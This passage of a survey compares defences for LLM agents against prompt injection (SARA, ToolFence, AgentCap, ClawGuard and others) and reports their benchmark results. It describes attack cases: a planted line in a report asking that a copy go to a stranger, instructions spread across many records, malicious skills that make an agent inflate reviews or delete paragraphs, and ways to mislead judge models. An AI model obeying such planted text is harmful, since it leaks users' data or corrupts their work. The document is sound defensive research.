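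| ToolFence | A list of permitted uses that a model derives from the request | The request, a reviewed list of tools and the checking program | Drafting the list and approving additions to it |
| AgentCap | A policy that a developer writes by hand | The policy, its labels for trusted and untrusted fields, and the signing keys | Nowhere in the check itself |

In ClawGuard, the operator's fixed rules always override the task rules. If the task rules allow access to a folder of login keys but the fixed rules ban it, the agent can't open the folder. ClawGuard's patterns for commands, file paths and network destinations suit an agent that runs commands on a computer better than one that sends email, because messages to Alice and to a stranger may use the same tool and mail server.

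ToolFence restricts the individual arguments of a call. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to a company called BillPay. Before the agent reads anything, an isolated model receives only the request and the tool definitions, which the operator has reviewed. It writes a capability, ToolFence's term for an entry that permits one kind of call. This capability specifies the payment tool, the recipient, the amount and a limit of one use. A program that doesn't use a language model then checks each call the agent proposes. It refuses a payment of $100 to anyone else, and it refuses a second payment to BillPay because the capability has already been used. If the user had asked the agent to pay the recipient named in a particular bill, the capability would instead specify that file as the only acceptable source for the recipient.

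If the first list leaves out a step that the task turns out to need, a second isolated model decides whether to add a capability. Its prompt describes where each argument would come from but omits the proposed values, which gives an attacker little room to plant text in the prompt. If the model agrees, the agent must propose the call again, and the program checks the actual values. ToolFence can reuse an approved pattern in later sessions without storing the values.

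AgentCap issues a signed token for each permitted call, and a gateway verifies the token just before the tool runs. In the example policy for a bank, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. The agent must already have permission to check the balance, and the recipient must appear in a source that is trusted under the policy, such as the user's request. These tokens are close to the capabilities that Hardy wanted for Tymshare's compiler. An agent can pass a token's authority to another agent, but can't extend the token's lifetime or budget in doing so.

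The model has to declare a purpose for each call, such as paying a bill. AgentCap doesn't take this as evidence of good intentions, since a misled model can declare anything. It only prevents the agent from using the resulting token for another purpose. The software also keeps a trust score for each agent, which starts at 0.8 and loses 30% with every refusal:

0.8 → 0.56 → 0.392 → 0.274

Below 0.3, the agent loses all its permissions. This stops an agent that keeps trying variations of a forbidden call, but an attacker who only wants to disrupt the work might be able to provoke three refusals.

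### The quarterly report under SARA

SARA keeps two records while the assistant works. One holds the actions that outside text has asked for, and the other holds what the assistant has established through steps that SARA allowed and that succeeded. Neither can add anything to the user's permission. Applied to the report, the process looks like this:

| Event | What SARA does |
|---|---|
| The user asks the assistant to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice | Writes a contract that permits sending this report to Alice |
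| A search returns a list of file names | Finds no request for action in the result, and records the search as a successful step |
| The assistant reads the report, which contains a planted line asking for a copy to go to a stranger | Records that outside text proposed the email tool with the stranger's address as recipient, and starts full reviews |
| The model proposes an email to Alice with the report attached | Allows it |
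| The model proposes a copy to the stranger | Refuses it and gives the model the reason |
| A later search returns a contact list with the stranger's address in it, and the model proposes the copy again | Refuses it again |

A separate model call, known as the probe, examines each tool result without the user's request. It isn't asked whether the text is malicious, only whether the text urges an action that the available tools could carry out. A polite request from a colleague would therefore also start full reviews. From then on, SARA reviews every call with an outside effect, and some reads. A call c passes only if it meets three conditions:

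Authorised(c) = Goal(c) and Chain(c) and Arguments(c)

The goal condition requires the call to stay within the contract. The chain condition requires the files or other objects the call depends on to come from earlier permitted steps that served the task. The arguments condition requires every argument value to have acceptable support, which can come from the user, those earlier steps or a harmless default.

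The email to Alice meets all three conditions. The user named her as the report's recipient, and a permitted search supplied the file. If the assistant had to look up her address, it could use the result because she was already in the contract. The copy to the stranger fails the goal condition because the contract doesn't list the stranger as a recipient. It also fails on its arguments because the address is supported only by the planted line.

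The contact list doesn't change this, because repetition can't make the stranger's address legitimate. SARA calls this rule No-History-Promotion. The user can still authorise the address by naming it. Switching the rule off raised the attack success rate from 0.06% to 0.65% on AgentDojo and from 0.17% to 0.75% on AgentDyn.

Removing the record of successful steps slightly reduced the number of successful attacks, but it also lowered the share of user tasks completed under attack from 63.4% to 53.5% in AgentDojo and from 54.9% to 42.1% in AgentDyn. Without this record, SARA has no sound basis for accepting a file name that the user never mentioned.

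SARA starts full reviews only after a tool result contains a request for action. This saves money, but it leaves SARA largely inactive against the overreach that Summer Yue's email agent showed, where no outside text was involved. A false address for Alice in the company directory would also pass, because a directory entry contains no request. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* places such errors outside its scope.

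### Attacks stopped and tasks completed

The researchers tested SARA with two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, which gave four settings. They ran nine other defences on the same tasks and attacks. The table shows the range over the four settings for SARA and three of the others.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Points lost on ordinary tasks without an attack |
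|---|---|---|
| None | 15.79–33.28% | – |
| AIRGuard | 13.32–27.01% | 6.9–11.1 |
| ClawGuard | 4.29–7.00% | 3.6–13.5 |
| CaMeL | 0.11–0.28% | 15.9–39.7 |
| SARA | 0.06–0.63% | 5.8–11.8 |

SARA's highest attack success rate, 0.63%, means about 33 successes in 5,202 attack runs. CaMeL let fewer attacks through in three of the four settings, so SARA's advantage is that the agent remains more useful. SARA also reduced successful attacks on four other models, although attacks on the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, still succeeded at rates of 1.64% and 1.75%. With GPT-4o-mini under attack, SARA's extra reviews increased input text to 1.91 times that of the unprotected agent in AgentDojo and 2.21 times in AgentDyn, where SARA used more than CaMeL did.

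Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on 949 attacks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent:

| Test | Model | Attack success, unprotected | Attack success, AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, unprotected | User tasks completed under attack, AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% | 74.88% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 75.68% | 75.04% |
| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% | 69.92% |
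| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 72.96% | 69.92% |

With AgentCap, usefulness fell by at most 4.18 points under attack and by 2.0 to 7.2 points without an attack. Each combination ran only once, so small differences may be due to chance. Each check took less than a fifth of a millisecond because it involves no language model.

Suresh and Gao also compared AgentCap with Progent, in which a model writes the rules for each task. With GPT-4o in AgentDojo, Progent stopped about as many attacks as AgentCap but completed only 59.64% of user tasks under attack, compared with 74.88% for AgentCap. Progent's rules often blocked arguments that the model hadn't anticipated. But AgentCap had an advantage, because the researchers had seen the benchmark's tool definitions and user tasks when they wrote its policies. They froze the policies before the tests and included no rules against particular attack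 texts, but a company would have to write its policy without knowing what its staff will ask for.

ToolFence faced a wider range of attacks. These are the results with the model Qwen3-max:

| Test | What the attacker controls | Attack success, unprotected | With ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Text in tool results | 21.2% | 0% |
| ASB | Text in tool results and stored memory | 40.2% | 4.2% |
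| MCPTox | Descriptions of tools | 38.1% | 6.1% |
| AgentLAB | Text spread over many records in a long task | 76.3% | 29.4% |

ToolFence lowered this model's score on ordinary tasks by between 1.3 and 4.3 points. On a subset of AgentDojo, it raised the average time per task from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds, compared with 81.7 seconds for CaMeL. In a separate test with Llama 3.3 70B on ASB, removing the argument checks raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing the option to add capabilities barely changed that rate, but the agent then completed fewer tasks under attack than with no protection.

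Zhao and colleagues measured how well agents completed web, operating-system and programming tasks with ClawGuard. Agents kept 87.4% of their normal completion rate when every request for approval was refused, and 95.1% with up to three approvals per task. The drop was largest on web tasks, where agents kept 78.5% without approvals. ClawGuard added only about 5% more text, far less than SARA, partly because pattern matching uses no tokens.

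### Permission from a vague request

All these systems need a precise permission to check calls against, but people often give vague instructions. When a user says "sort out the invoice from the caterer", the software has to infer whether this includes paying it. Interpreting the request too narrowly blocks useful work, while interpreting it broadly allows an attacker to do more.

Guessing too narrowly what a task needs can stop an agent from completing it. Li and colleagues, who built the AgentDyn test, found that GPT-4o completed 53.3% of its tasks without a defence and 6.7% with Progent. The tasks offer about 33 tools on average, and Progent's model-written rules gradually blocked most of those the agent still needed. SARA has a similar trade-off. Removing its final veto on unsupported arguments raised completion of ordinary tasks by about three percentage points, but it also raised attack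 success to 2.49% in AgentDojo and 2.73% in AgentDyn.

ClawGuard, ToolFence and AgentCap handle vagueness differently. ClawGuard lets the user correct the draft rules before work starts, so it needs the user's attention once instead of at every step. But the user has to notice a missing or excessive rule in a list of file paths and web domains. ToolFence starts with a narrow permission and widens it when a task requires more. AgentCap leaves the decision to whoever writes the policy, who can think about it calmly but doesn't know the particular request. None of them can determine what the user wanted but never said, so it seems right to ask the user when two readings of a request differ in an important way, such as whether money leaves the account.

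### A judge that an attacker can mislead

Planted text that misleads the assistant may also mislead a second model that checks the assistant. The main defence is to keep outside text away from the models that define what is permitted. SARA's contract and ToolFence's first list depend only on trusted input, so a line in the quarterly report can't alter either.

The later judgements are more exposed to attack. SARA's probe has to read the planted line. If an attacker's wording makes the probe conclude that the line urges an action, this does no harm, because the probe can't grant permission. But if the wording hides the request from the probe, SARA may never start its full reviews. The final review also relies on the results of earlier steps, which can contain an attacker's text. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* acknowledges that these judgements can be wrong and offers no formal guarantee.

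ToolFence had the most trouble in AgentLAB, where attackers spread their instructions over several records so that the harmful step looked like a necessary part of the job. The judging model sometimes approved capabilities that were too broad, so the checking program didn't stop these attacks even though it enforced the capabilities correctly. Using a judge for every call, without the fixed checks, did worse in the ASB test, with 7.0% of attacks succeeding instead of 5.1% and twice the running time.

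AgentCap avoids the problem at run time because its decisions follow from the policy. This makes it the closest of the four to Anderson's reference monitor, but the policy can be wrong. With GPT-4o, some attacks succeeded through arguments that the policy didn't protect, and others succeeded because a value arrived through a field that nobody had labelled untrusted. Suresh and Gao's tools search a policy for contradictions and dangerous combinations before anyone uses it. In a customer service policy, they found that the rules for deleting a customer could never all be met.

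### What fixed attacks can hide

None of the attacks in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* adapted to SARA. Suresh and Gao list adaptive attackers as future work. A program refined AgentLAB's attacks against a different model and then left them unchanged, so an attacker who refined attacks against ToolFence itself might succeed more than 29.4% of the time.

Results also depend heavily on who runs the tests. When ClawGuard's developers tested it, at most 0.92% of attacks with planted text succeeded (so the 100% defence success claimed in their summary doesn't quite hold for InjecAgent). In SARA's tests of ClawGuard, between 4.29% and 7.00% succeeded. *AIRGuard* (2026) reports that its software cut attack success from 20.9% to 3.3% with one Claude model and from 36.3% to 5.5% with another. In SARA's tests, which used different attacks and weaker models, AIRGuard was only slightly better than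 no defence. Researchers may tune their own system more carefully than its rivals, even when they use the rivals' official settings.

Results for the same model or defence also vary between papers. Unprotected GPT-5.4 resisted every AgentDojo attack in Zhao and colleagues' tests, but 33.23% of attacks succeeded in Suresh and Gao's, which turned its reasoning off. CaMeL completed no AgentDyn tasks in Li and colleagues' tests but 25% to 49% in SARA's, which used other models and 141 tasks instead of 60. Comparisons within one set of tests are therefore much more informative than comparisons between papers. Li and colleagues also say that AgentDyn's attacks are weak against the latest models, so a low attack success rate on AgentDyn may be little evidence that a defence works.

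Fan and colleagues reply that rewording an attack doesn't help if the check depends on where a value came from, since a stranger's address is still web text however the request is worded. This is a good argument if the labels are correct, but when they are wrong nearly a quarter of the time, an attacker could target the labelling instead, for example by getting the model to transform an address until the software can no longer trace its source.

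### Harm inside a permitted call

Planted text can still put a false statement into a permitted email, as in the example of the boss's schedule. PACT deliberately lets outside text fill the body of a message, and Fan and colleagues say PACT doesn't cover harmful content there. Some of the attacks that succeeded against AgentCap targeted only a text answer, so there was no tool call to check.

ClawGuard's remaining failures were largely of this type. They came from skills, which are packages of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. One skill told the agent to give high scores to environmentally friendly websites without reviewing them. Another told it to delete from documents any paragraphs that mention words such as "climate" or "diversity". The agent was allowed to write reviews and edit documents, so each call looked like normal work. Rules about tools and file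 paths would not catch the missing paragraphs, which a person would find by comparing the edited document with the original.

Calls that are each permitted can also do harm in large numbers. Surapani and colleagues identify how to limit the combined effect of many calls as one of the main unsolved problems. A cap on the number of calls helps if the designer knows the right number, as with one payment for one bill. It is less useful for an assistant that may legitimately read hundreds of emails, any of which could contain something that shouldn't leave the company.

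### When the user hands over the decision

If a user tells the assistant to do whatever an email says, the sender's instructions seem to have the user's permission. SARA isn't designed for this case, but people do give such instructions. They leave the check with the least to compare a call with, even though this is when a stranger has the most influence over the assistant.

ToolFence has a milder form of this problem. In a test of 285 unauthorised proposals, its strictest version let through five, all from one task in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. ToolFence accepted the number because it appeared in the request. Checking provenance can't detect this kind of fraud if the user has been tricked into typing the fraudster's account number.

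Many instructions from outsiders are harmless and necessary. A website may tell the assistant to fetch a one-time code from the user's mailbox and enter it on a login page. If the user asked the assistant to log in to that site, Li, Cao and Xiao would have the software allow this step because it serves the request, but refuse to send the code anywhere else. The website can specify steps only within the limits of the user's request.

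A user who tells the assistant to "do whatever the email says" sets no such limit, but the operator still can. ClawGuard's fixed rules apply whatever the user has confirmed, and AgentCap issues no token for a call outside its policy. A company could use either kind of rule to block the assistant from the salary folder and to require a person's approval for new payees. The sender of the email could still waste the user's time or get the wrong meeting cancelled, but couldn't obtain the salaries, and couldn't get a payment sent to a new account without someone else's approval.
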